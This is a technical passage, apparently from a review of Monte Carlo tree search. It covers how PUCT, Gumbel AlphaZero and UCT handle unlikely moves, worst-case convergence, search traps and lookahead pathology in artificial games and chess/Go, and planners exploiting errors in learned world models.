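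The last column applies the formula for y to the information available to the search at that point. It jumps from 0.01% to 80% at a single evaluation, and the visit counts need another 240,000 simulations to match it. If both true values had been available from the start, the formula would have favored the unlikely move after about 1,600 simulations. Most of the delay up to 20,000 simulations therefore comes from the search procedure, which had not yet evaluated the move and then needed time to accumulate visits to it.

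The number of simulations before a move's first visit also does not depend on how good the move is. A move that won the game outright, with the same prior and starting value, would still need 10,000 simulations to get its first visit.

A lower starting value makes the wait much longer, because the unlikely move's bonus must also make up the difference between that value and 0.50.

| Starting value of unvisited moves | First visit to the unlikely move | Most visits from about |
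|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.45 | 270,000 | 540,000 |
| 0.40 | 1.02 million | 2.04 million |
| 0 | 25 million | 50 million |

When the shortfall is large, the first visit comes after roughly (shortfall / (c × prior))² simulations. For a starting value of 0.45, this gives (0.05 / 0.0001)², or 250,000, which is close to the exact figure. AlphaZero starts unvisited moves at 0. The version of MuZero in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* starts them at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree. A starting value of 0.60 would bring the first visit forward to about simulation 100, but in Go the program would then also use simulations on hundreds of other moves that the network had rated as unlikely, usually correctly.

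Because AlphaGo rescaled its priors, these counts are no estimate of how long it took to find move 37.

### When a search must improve on its prior

The policy improvement theorem compares an old policy, or way of choosing actions, with a new one. Let V(s) be the expected result of following the old policy from state s, and Q(s,a) the expected result of taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy. Suppose that in every state, Q(s,a) averaged over the new policy's choice of actions is at least V(s). Then the expected result of following the new policy from any state s is also at least V(s).

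The proof replaces the old policy with the new one, one decision at a time. By assumption, using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards has a value of at least V(s). The same applies at the state reached after that step, so using the new policy for two steps is no worse than using it for one, and so on to the end of the game. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes planning with tree search as a small-scale version of this cycle, in which the program evaluates a policy, improves it and evaluates the result.

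The exact solution y passes the theorem's test whenever the value estimates are correct. Copying the prior is always allowed and carries no penalty, so the objective's maximum is at least the prior's average value. Therefore y's average value exceeds the prior's by at least λ times the divergence between them. A search that followed y exactly could move far from its prior only if the gain in estimated value were correspondingly large.

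That gain is real only if the estimates give the true results of following the old policy and the model correctly predicts what each action leads to, which a learned world model may fail to do. In a game, the values must also be right for the opponent the agent faces. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes that an improvement measured with approximate values does not by itself guarantee a true one, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) likewise makes the guarantee depend on reliable value estimates and correct backups. In the two-move example, suppose the search estimates the unlikely move at 0.55 when it is really worth 0.30. The visit counts would be the same as if the estimate were correct, and at 25,000 simulations the program would lose 0.20 in value by choosing that move over the one its prior correctly favored. KataGo's estimates for looped groups were wrong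 in this way, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement in those positions. In some artificial games, looking further ahead makes decisions worse, an effect researchers call lookahead pathology.

### A search that does worse than its own network

Even with correct values, a search with few simulations can fall short of the guarantee, because AlphaZero acts on visit counts and not on y. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which actions A, B and C have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. An agent that draws its action from the prior gets an average value of 0.2. If the agent instead uses two simulations to examine its two most probable actions and plays the better one, it examines A and B, finds that both are worth 0, and gets 0.

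PUCT makes the same mistake. If unvisited actions start at 0 and c is 1, the first simulation goes to A. The scores for A, B and C are then 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, so the second goes to B. C gets its first visit in the fourth simulation and has the most visits from the sixth onward. With a budget of two simulations, the agent does worse than it would by sampling an action from its network's probabilities. It does no worse than it would by always playing the network's most probable action, which is A and also earns 0.

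Danihelka and colleagues point out that the random noise AlphaZero adds to its prior in training does not restore the guarantee, because it can worsen a prior that was already optimal. Their own fix, Gumbel AlphaZero, also uses randomness, but makes the final choice of action depend on the same random values.

1. For each action, the program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to log P(a).
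2. It searches only the n actions with the largest totals.
3. From these it plays the action with the largest g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function and the g(a) are the same numbers as before.

The Gumbel distribution ensures that the action with the largest total in step 1 is a random draw from the prior. In the example, it is A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The program always includes that action in its search. It plays a different one only if adding σ(q(a)) gives that other action a larger total, which requires a higher value. So the choice is at least as good as the draw from the prior for every set of random numbers, and therefore on average.

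For the three actions, C has one of the two largest totals with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.49. If σ gives the values enough weight, the program plays C whenever C is one of those two, so it earns about 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for the prior and 0 for the original search.

With a larger simulation budget, the program examines each candidate more than once. Danihelka and colleagues replace PUCT at the root with Sequential Halving because PUCT was designed to give good results throughout the simulations, whereas only the final choice matters at the root. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, Sequential Halving divides 50 simulations among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining eight, and continues until one is left.

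They also change the network's training targets. The program assumes that an unvisited action has the average value of the network's own policy, then raises or lowers each prior according to the actions' values. An unvisited action's target is therefore no longer zero. If a search tried A and B and found a value of 0 for both, C has an assumed value of 0.2. When σ(q) is just q, C's target is 0.2 × e^0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^0.2), or about 0.23. This is higher than its prior of 0.2 because A and B have lower values, although no simulation tried C.

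On 9-by-9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer simulations. Both programs search with a learned world model, so these results support the repair even where the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold. On the full-size Go board with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel version matched or slightly exceeded MuZero, which is expected if the original flaw matters mainly when there are few simulations for many actions.

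Training directly on y helps for a similar reason. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* describes a version of MuZero that uses y for searching, acting and training. On Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, this version scored well above ordinary MuZero at five simulations per step, and the two scored about the same from about 24. Most of the gain at five simulations came from using y as the training target, because five visits can express only a few coarse proportions. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses chess and 9-by-9 Go to compare alternatives to the Gumbel program's improvement rule.

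The Gumbel guarantee applies to average results, so the program can still miss the best move. In the full-size Go experiments, it considered 16 of 362 possible actions, and a move with a prior of one in ten thousand will seldom be among them when many others have much larger priors. For evaluation games of Go, Danihelka and colleagues set the random numbers to zero. This removes one source of unpredictability, but the candidates are then the moves with the highest priors, and the proof no longer applies. They found that leaving the randomness in did not weaken play.

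### Searches that sample their simulations

PUCT uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, which makes it slow on hardware that works best on large batches. Two papers from 2026 describe faster searches that also differ in how they come to examine unlikely moves.

Frankston and Howard remove the dependence by distributing all simulations in advance according to the prior. They then compute y at each position from the values below it, starting at the ends of the tree. In the board game Othello with 1,024 simulations, a search from one position took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. Across three games, networks trained this way reached similar quality in about a third of the time.

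In the two-move position, a budget of 2,048 simulations leaves 2,047 after one is used on the position itself. The unlikely move receives 0.2 of these on average, so it gets one in about a fifth of searches and none in the rest. Its final probability is zero if it gets none. If it gets one, λ is 1/√2,047 and the formula gives it 56%, so a single randomly assigned evaluation is enough to rank it first. An ordinary PUCT search with this budget would never have tried it.

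Working back through the tree also matters because a move's value depends on what the agent does next. Frankston and Howard give an example in which going left is worth 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. If the agent were equally likely to pick either option, going right would be worth −0.5. Their method first computes y for the second choice. This y strongly favors 2, so the computed value of going right is almost 2. That value is correct only if the agent chooses well at the second choice.

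*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* instead draws many paths at once and updates the tree between batches. It draws them from the Gumbel program's improved policy, which multiplies each prior by an exponential of the action's estimated value, rather than from y. To avoid drawing the same path repeatedly, it flattens the probabilities, so it tries unlikely moves far more often. It later weights each path to correct for the change, so these moves aren't automatically rated more highly. For example, if it flattens the probabilities by taking square roots and the two value estimates are still equal, the move with a prior of 0.0001 has about a 1% chance on each draw, and its result counts for about a hundredth as much in the average.

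The same paper identifies a limit on how much extra computing power can help. The classical analysis assumes that evaluations are independent and right on average, so their errors cancel as simulations accumulate. But a neural network returns the same number every time it evaluates the same position, so repeating the evaluation does not reduce the error. Evaluating different positions can help, but averaging will not remove a mistake that the network makes in all of them, as KataGo did with loops.

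### Eventual convergence and how long it can take

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced an earlier form of tree search, UCT, in 2006. It has no policy prior. At each node it picks the action with the largest

average reward + √(2 ln(visits to the node) / visits to the action).

The logarithm keeps growing while the search ignores an action, so the search keeps returning to every action, however long it runs. The convergence proof starts at the deepest choices, where the search settles on the best action. This makes the rewards one level higher nearly stable, so the same argument applies there, and so on up to the root. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, express the result in terms of regret, the total reward lost by not always following the best path. After some initial period, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulations, so the average loss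 per simulation falls to zero.

The theorem does not specify how long the initial period lasts, and Coquelin and Munos built an example in which it is extremely long. An agent has up to D choices between stopping and continuing. Stopping at the first gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, at the second (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last, but continuing every time gives a reward of 1. With D at 20, the rewards for stopping start at 0.95 and fall by 0.05 each time, so continuing looks like a mistake at every choice before the last.

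Until the search first reaches the prize, stopping at any point gives a reward at least 1/D higher than the average reward it has seen from continuing. Only the exploration bonus can make up this difference. If the next position along the path needs m visits, the bonus formula implies that the current one needs at least exp(m / 2D²) visits. Once m is large compared with D², each step back towards the start puts the previous requirement into an exponent. Coquelin and Munos explain that UCT's bonus comes from a statistical bound for rewards drawn from a fixed distribution. However, the distribution of rewards below a node changes as the search changes which moves it favours, so the score can lie below the branch's real value for a very long time.

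*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends it to the PUCT rule. The analysis assumes equal priors for both actions and value estimates that are plain averages of the rewards received, with no network to recognize a promising position. If the next position needs m visits, the current one then needs at least (m / (c × P × D))², so the requirement roughly squares with each step back from the prize. For D = 20 and c = 4, the position twelve steps before the prize needs at least 4,096 visits. The positions before it need about 10,000, then 69,000, 3 million and 5 billion, and the starting position needs more than 10^107. (The paper prints a bound of 10^200, but its formula gives that figure only with natural logarithms in place of base-2 ones.) By comparison, checking every path through a tree of twenty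 two-way choices would take about a million steps.

This is a worst case that a program can avoid in several ways. Orseau and Munos note that their bound does not apply to a search that never revisits endings it has already seen. A value network that could detect the prize from a distance would also prevent the worst case. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) describes a different search method that avoids the explosion on this example, but cautions that such examples do not make it the better choice for games against an opponent or for environments with chance.

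Coquelin and Munos also tried modifying UCT itself, using bonuses large enough to make each branch's score a true upper bound on its value. The modified search cannot favor a worse branch for as long, but it is slower in easy cases. If one of two branches contained only zeros and the other only ones, it would still divide its simulations almost evenly between them for a time that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

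## Experiments on artificial games: errors made by the search itself

Researchers can tell a search's mistakes from its discoveries only in games where they know the right move. They have used computer-generated game trees, invented board games and the last stages of chess and Go, which other programs can solve exactly. Most of the searches tested are UCT, which has no policy prior, so a bad prior cannot explain its losing moves. Its only model is the evaluation at the end of each simulation, usually a random playout or a scoring formula.

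### Forced losses that averages hide

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a search trap as a position that a player has entered by a bad move and from which the opponent can force a quick win. The trap's level is the number of moves the win takes, counting both players' moves. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent can win on the next move whatever the reply was.

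Chess programs traditionally find such wins with minimax search, which examines every continuation to a fixed depth and assumes that both players always choose their best move. A single winning reply for the opponent therefore gives a move the value −1. MCTS averages the results of its simulations, so one bad line among many good ones barely changes the move's average.

Suppose a player can choose between a safe move, worth +0.2 whatever happens next, and a trap move. Each position after the trap move offers four choices, and the opponent wins only by finding the one correct choice at every turn. Otherwise, the player gets +0.3. In a level-1 trap, the opponent's four replies are worth −1, +0.3, +0.3 and +0.3 to the player, an average of −0.025. The table gives the averages for deeper traps when both sides move at random.

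| Trap level | Random continuations that reach the loss | Average value of the trap move | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | −0.025 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 in 16 | +0.219 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 in 64 | +0.280 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 in 256 | +0.295 | −1 |

Averaging rejects the level-1 trap but prefers each of the deeper ones to the safe move.

On the opponent's turns, UCT favors the replies that have worked best for the opponent so far. Once it finds the winning line, it returns there more often, and the trap move's average falls toward −1. Ramanujan and colleagues tested how soon this happens in chess, allowing UCT to examine as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. On a board with a level-5 trap, UCT valued its favorite move at −0.056 and the trap move at −0.066. With a level-7 trap, the values were +0.011 and +0.004. Only the level-1 trap showed a clear difference, with the favorite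 at −0.083 and the trap move at −0.250. UCT still ranked the trap move below its favorite on all the boards reported, so these figures show how small the margin is, but not how often UCT would play the losing move.

More simulations of the trap did not solve the problem. The researchers started UCT inside the trap, so every simulation passed through it, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT soon rated the level-3 trap as lost, but its estimates for the level-5 and level-7 traps stayed above −0.15, except in some runs that found the level-7 win. UCT searched too deep in the level-7 trap, spending nearly 95% of its time more than seven moves ahead, and sometimes as far as twenty, although the win lay within seven moves.

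Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 200 grandmaster games and found a shallow trap in roughly 12% of the positions reached after 47 moves by either side. They considered similar traps unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board, and suggested this as one reason UCT had succeeded in Go and failed in chess. AlphaZero later played chess extremely well with a tree search that also averages. Its policy prior can direct simulations to the opponent's winning reply, and its value network can recognize a lost position before the game ends. But the prior helps only if it rates that reply as likely, and AlphaGo's prior did not rate Lee Sedol's move 78 as likely.

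### Optimistic moves

A single refutation is also harder to detect in an average when the opponent has more replies. In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson studied what they call optimistic moves, which look excellent unless the opponent immediately makes one particular reply. They used a variant of Breakthrough, a game in which pawns move forward and capture diagonally, and a player wins by getting a pawn to the far side of the board.

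In their test position, White can win by advancing a pawn in the middle. White can also advance a pawn on the left, which threatens to win unless Black captures immediately, in which case Black has a certain win. The researchers ran the search 1,000 times at each of seven budgets, from 500,000 to 50 million positions examined, and varied the number of Black's possible replies by removing pawns from the middle.

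| Middle pawns per side | Smallest tested budget at which most runs chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 million |
| 4 | 25 million |
| 6 | None up to 50 million |

With six pawns per side, all 1,000 runs chose the optimistic move at a budget of one million positions. The number fell to 734 at five million, rose to 945 at ten million and reached zero at 25 million. By then the search had found the refutation of its own move, but it made the same mistake about an optimistic move by Black. Every run defended against that move, although no defense was needed, and 991 runs still did so at 50 million positions.

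Finnsson and Björnsson found another weakness in a racing game. Each side has ten runners, some of which can advance, and White loses against perfect play if it ever moves a runner other than its most advanced one. MCTS won less often when more runners could advance, although this gave it more good plans at the start. Each plan would win if the program followed it to the end, but the program loses if it mixes them. The researchers suspect that random variation between searches makes it switch plans.

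### Games in which longer searches choose worse

Traps and optimistic moves can delay the right choice for a very long time, but more search should eventually correct the errors they cause. In lookahead pathology, by contrast, searching longer leads to worse decisions. Researchers discovered it in minimax search in the 1980s, using artificial games. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) looked for it in UCT.

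Critical win-loss games are a family of artificial two-player games. A computer builds the game tree downward from the starting position and labels every position with the player who wins under best play. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman had earlier experimented with artificial games containing critical moves, which a player must get right to win (*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, 2012).

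1. If the player to move is losing, every move leads to another position that this player loses.
2. If the player to move is winning, the computer picks one move at random and makes it keep the win.
3. Each of the winning player's other moves throws the win away with probability γ, the critical rate.

When γ = 0, no move is ever a mistake, and when γ = 1, the winning player always has exactly one correct move. The games can be very large because the computer can determine each label without searching and can wait to create each position until the search reaches it.

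When the critical rate is high, the positions far below a good move look almost the same as those far below a bad one. The next table shows the share of positions won for the player making the first choice, when γ is 1 and every position has two moves.

| Moves after the choice | After the right move | After the wrong move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
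| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

Each further move multiplies the difference by k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b), where b is the number of moves in each position. Here k is 0.5, so after ten moves the difference is about 0.1 points. At γ = 0.5, k is 0.75 and the difference after ten moves is still 5.6 points. In the long run, the shares on both sides alternate between 1/(1 + k) and k/(1 + k), or two thirds and one third in this example. (The paper's formula for the shares at a finite depth has a slip in an exponent, which gives the starting position a share above 100%, but the limits are correct.)

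Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem uses these shrinking differences. In their version of UCT, the exploration bonus is c√(log n(s) / n(a)), where n(s) counts visits to the position and n(a) visits to the action. The theorem says that when γ = 1, a search with a budget of N positions will show lookahead pathology if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N)),

even if every evaluation is correct.

The condition makes the search spread its visits evenly. Average values lie between 0 and 1, so the averages of two moves can differ by at most 1. The next simulation is therefore sure to go to the less visited move only if the two exploration bonuses differ by more than 1. This difference is smallest, about c√(2 log N / N³), when each move has about half the visits. Setting it equal to 1 gives the condition. UCT then fills the tree one level at a time, and most of the evaluations in its averages come from the deepest levels,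 where the two moves look alike.

With two moves per position, the correct branch contains one more winning position than the wrong branch at each level. Ten full levels hold 1,023 positions in each branch, and the correct branch has only ten more wins. If the search stops partway through a level, the positions it happened to reach there can give the wrong branch the higher average. The error comes from averaging the evaluations, because minimax would choose correctly with the same perfect evaluations, as would a program that looked only one move ahead.

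No practical search meets the theorem's condition. It requires a constant of about 330 for 100 positions and about 233,000 for 10,000 positions, whereas Finnsson and Björnsson used about 1.4. Nguyen and Ramanujan therefore tested much smaller values than the theorem requires.

Their main experiments used games 50 moves deep, with critical rates of 0.9 and 1, three branching factors and five exploration constants. To imitate a real evaluation, they collected the scores that the chess program Stockfish gave, without looking ahead, to won and lost positions. For each artificial position, they drew a score at random from the won or the lost group. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000, and divided its accuracy at each budget by its accuracy at 10. A ratio below 1 means longer search made UCT less accurate.

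At γ = 1, UCT showed pathology with every branching factor, exploration constant and type of evaluation tested. At γ = 0.9, pathology appeared mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. The result at γ = 1 also held in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep, and largely held with evaluations modelled on Othello. With perfect evaluations, pathology remained only when the exploration constant was high. More exploration is a common remedy for a search that neglects a good move, but here it made the pathology worse.

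### From artificial games to chess and Go programs

To compare their games with chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in several samples of about 20,000 chess positions each. Some samples came from random play and others from a player that chose among Stockfish's top three moves. They used a Stockfish search 20 moves deep as a substitute for the true result. In 40–50% of positions, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the predicted winner. After 36 moves by either side, most positions had a critical rate below 0.1 or above 0.9.

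These measurements may overstate how unforgiving chess is, because the researchers recorded only which side Stockfish's score favored. In a drawn position, a slightly inferior move can change the sign of the score without changing the result. Critical rates also vary during a real game, while the artificial games keep them constant.

A stronger reason for caution is that minimax search also showed pathology in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above, yet deeper minimax search has generally made chess programs stronger. The artificial games must therefore lack some property that protects real games from pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest local similarity, the tendency of nearby positions to have similar values. The random evaluations may matter too, because a real program's errors in neighboring positions are related, and its network may recognize features that warn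 of a coming loss. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test a search with a policy prior or a network trained on its own games.

Experiments on solved chess endgames suggest that such a search usually benefits from more simulations. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, against tablebases, which list the correct result of every endgame position. The program's policy prior predicts which moves its own search will choose. In 20.6 million positions with four pieces, a strong network without search made 47,581 moves that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714 such moves.

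Results from Go endgames were less reassuring. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used puzzles in which White can win by half a point and an exact solver has identified every winning move. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the 22 original puzzles without search and 74% with 100 simulations. But as the limit was raised to 102,400 simulations, its success rate first rose and then declined. A much weaker network improved steadily over the same range.

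In one puzzle, KataGo never settled on the only winning move. A long search instead favored a losing move with a low prior, which received almost all the simulations after the count passed 25,600. KataGo estimated less than a 40% chance of winning for every move, so it did not recognize that the position was won. The value estimates were therefore partly responsible for the error, and with so few puzzles, the decline does not establish that KataGo suffers from lookahead pathology in general.

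### Errors that come from the settings

Two programs with the same network and even the same search tree can play different moves if they use different rules for the final choice. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaGo play the most visited move, while Nguyen and Ramanujan's UCT plays the move with the highest average value. KataGo can use a third rule, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each move's value and plays the move with the highest result. The margin is larger for moves with fewer visits. In this invented example, it is 0.8 divided by the square root of the visit count.

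| Move | Visits | Average value | Value minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| B | 100 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C | 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The three rules choose A, C and B respectively. In KataGo, the third rule adds 100 Elo points or more at similar search lengths.

Either of the simpler rules can choose the wrong move if the search stops just after a discovery. Visit counts take time to catch up with a new value estimate. In one endgame studied by Haque and colleagues, the value of the winning move jumped at about 2,200 simulations, but the program did not play it until 2,700. A rule based on value reacts faster, but it can pick an overvalued move if the search stops before finding the refutation.

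The same endgame illustrates the horizon effect, an error that occurs when an important consequence lies just beyond the point where the search stops. In the classic case, a chess program that cannot avoid a loss makes pointless threats or sacrifices that push the loss past the search depth, then scores the line as if the loss had been avoided. MCTS has no single fixed depth, but each line ends in an evaluation that may miss what comes next. In the endgame, the prior slightly favored the winning pawn move, at 0.356 against 0.348 for a king move that only draws. The network gave a higher value to the position after the king move, so the search chose that move despite the prior at budgets up to 1,600 simulations. It switched to the pawn move only when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win.

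Exploration noise, which AlphaZero adds to its prior during training, can make an unlikely move the most visited one if the moves' values are close. Suppose ten likely moves have priors of about 0.1 each, and an eleventh has a prior of 0.0001 but is equally good. If a quarter of the new prior comes from noise, and the noise gives the eleventh move 0.8, that move's prior rises to 0.2 while the others fall below 0.13. It then receives the most simulations only because of the noise. Programs normally leave the noise out in matches.

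During training, programs also draw some of the moves they play at random. AlphaGo Zero did this for the first 30 moves of each training game, choosing each move with a probability equal to its share of the search's visits. If inferior moves receive 10% of the visits at every turn, a program has about a 96% chance of playing at least one in 30 draws. This variety is useful in training, but someone who saw only the game record might mistake a random draw for a deliberate choice.

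Simulations that run at the same time cannot use one another's results. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik) describes a method in which several processors share one tree. The method needs a "virtual loss": the program temporarily counts an unfinished simulation as a loss so that other processors will try different moves. Some simulations therefore explore moves that a search running one simulation at a time would have skipped. *An Analysis of Virtual Loss in Parallel MCTS* (Mirsoleimani, Plaat and colleagues, 2017) notes that this search is faster but also wastes more of its simulations.

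According to the settings guide for Leela Chess Zero, evaluating more positions in one batch may weaken play slightly, especially in short searches. The engine's default batch size is 256, so a search of 800 simulations would receive new information only about four times if every batch were full. Small differences in timing can also change the order in which results arrive, so two runs with identical settings may choose different moves. Haque and colleagues used a single processing thread to avoid this.

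### What repeating or lengthening a search can reveal

Repeating a search with the same budget reveals only those causes of error that vary between runs. Running a longer search reveals many of the other causes, if the extra simulations reach the missing information.

| Cause | Repeating at the same budget | Lengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Search trap or optimistic move | Often repeats the error | Usually exposes it, but may take an impractical number of simulations |
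| Lookahead pathology | May show unstable choices | Shows falling accuracy if the right move is known |
| Final-move rule | Seldom exposes it | Often brings the rules into agreement |
| Stopping just after a discovery | Exposes it only near the changeover | Exposes it |
| Exploration noise | Exposes it if the noise changes | Reduces its effect when the moves differ in value |
| Random final move | Exposes it | Reduces it only if visits concentrate on one move |
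| Parallel simulations | Exposes choices that depend on timing | Often reduces the effect |
| Horizon effect | Usually repeats the error | Exposes it once the search reaches the consequence |

The final-move rule is the easiest cause to check, because the program can apply every rule to the same finished tree without running another simulation. Agreement between repeated searches does not prove that a move is good, since all 1,000 runs of the Breakthrough search agreed on a losing move at one million positions. Running a single search for longer can also lead to a worse choice. In another of Husna and Müller's puzzles, KataGo began to choose a winning move after 1,600 simulations but later switched to a losing one. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance across a range of search budgets before using UCT in a new setting.

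## Experiments with learned world models: when the planner finds the model's errors

In the artificial games, the search always knew which position a move led to. An agent with a learned world model has to predict this, and an error in the prediction may make an action look better than it is. Longer searches give the agent more chances to find such an action. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that a search in a learned model converges on whatever is best in the model, which can be arbitrarily bad in the real environment. In this section, "the model" means the world model, and several of the planners discussed below have no policy prior.

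### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose every action is really worth 0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is usually much too high.

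| Actions compared | Average estimate for the best-looking action | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ more. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighboring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the option that looks best is actually the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the figure in the original paper. When they differ by three standard deviations, the choice is right 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

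The curse is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent has 10 familiar actions, each worth 0.5, and estimates their values with errors of standard deviation 0.1. It also has 100 unfamiliar actions, each worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. The best-looking familiar action will appear to be worth about 0.65, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 2.5. The agent will almost always choose an unfamiliar action and lose 0.5.

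Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moves it further when the error is likely to be large. If true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction multiplies each estimate by 0.25 / (0.25 + e²), where e is the standard deviation of that estimate's error. This reduces the familiar action's estimate from 0.65 to 0.63 and the unfamiliar action's from 2.5 to 0.50, so the agent now usually chooses a familiar action. But the correction needs a value of e for every action, which an ordinary neural network does not supply.

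### A controller trained inside its model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the controller that survived longest, using these predictions in place of the game.

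During play, the controller computes each action in one step from the current frame and the predicting network's memory, without planning. The optimization happened during training, when the algorithm compared many controllers by their scores in the model, so the curse applied to the choice of controller, not to the choice of each action.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move in ways that made it disappear. These movements worked only in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The controller also received the model's internal memory as input, which made it easier to find movements that disturbed the predictions.

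Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model draws the next frame from its predicted probabilities. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
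| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than chance. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does. This accounts for most of the gap between the model score and the real score at that temperature, and the controller didn't need to exploit the model in any clever way. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. With more randomness than that, the model became too difficult to learn from, and the real score fell again.

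### Values learned from impossible states

A model's errors can also enter the value estimates that an agent uses to make later decisions. In the *Dyna* family of methods, an agent learns from real experience and from transitions simulated by its model. In each update, the agent moves its value estimate for an action toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the model predicts a next state that cannot occur, the agent learns from a value it has never corrected through real experience.

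In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) studied what they call hallucinated values. They built Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the center and a border that the agent can never enter. The agent's model was perfect except for one deliberate flaw: it predicted moves from the edge into the border. All values started at 1, so the border looked attractive.

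Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth and the agent stands beside the border, 20 moves from the goal. Walking to the goal is worth 0.9^19, or about 0.14. A simulated step into the border leads to a state with a value of 1, so the agent values that step at 0.9 and tries to take it. The border blocks the agent, so it never experiences anything that would directly lower the border's value.

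Aminmansour and colleagues ran five versions of Dyna 30 times each, for 250,000 steps per run. Three versions updated the values of real states toward those of simulated ones. Their rewards rose a little and then leveled off, and value maps after 100,000 steps showed high values along the edge, far from the only reward. The other two versions simulated backward from real states, so every update was toward the value of a state the agent had actually experienced. These versions collected much more reward.

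Borderworld was designed to produce this failure, so the researchers repeated the comparison on three standard tasks, with models learned from 100,000 samples. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions performed worse than an agent that did no simulation. In Cart Pole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, two of the three vulnerable versions performed better than that agent. One of the two backward versions also did badly in Puddleworld, probably because it spread information about rewards too slowly. Hallucinated values are therefore a likely cause of the failures on these tasks, but the versions differ in other ways that also affect learning.

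Letting the model keep learning during play did not remove the problem. An agent that pursues a falsely high value at least collects data about that part of the environment, but it avoids actions with falsely low values, so the model gets no new examples to correct those mistakes. Some actions that an agent rates as unlikely may be good ones that its model misjudged early on.

### How accurate MuZero's model is for unlikely actions

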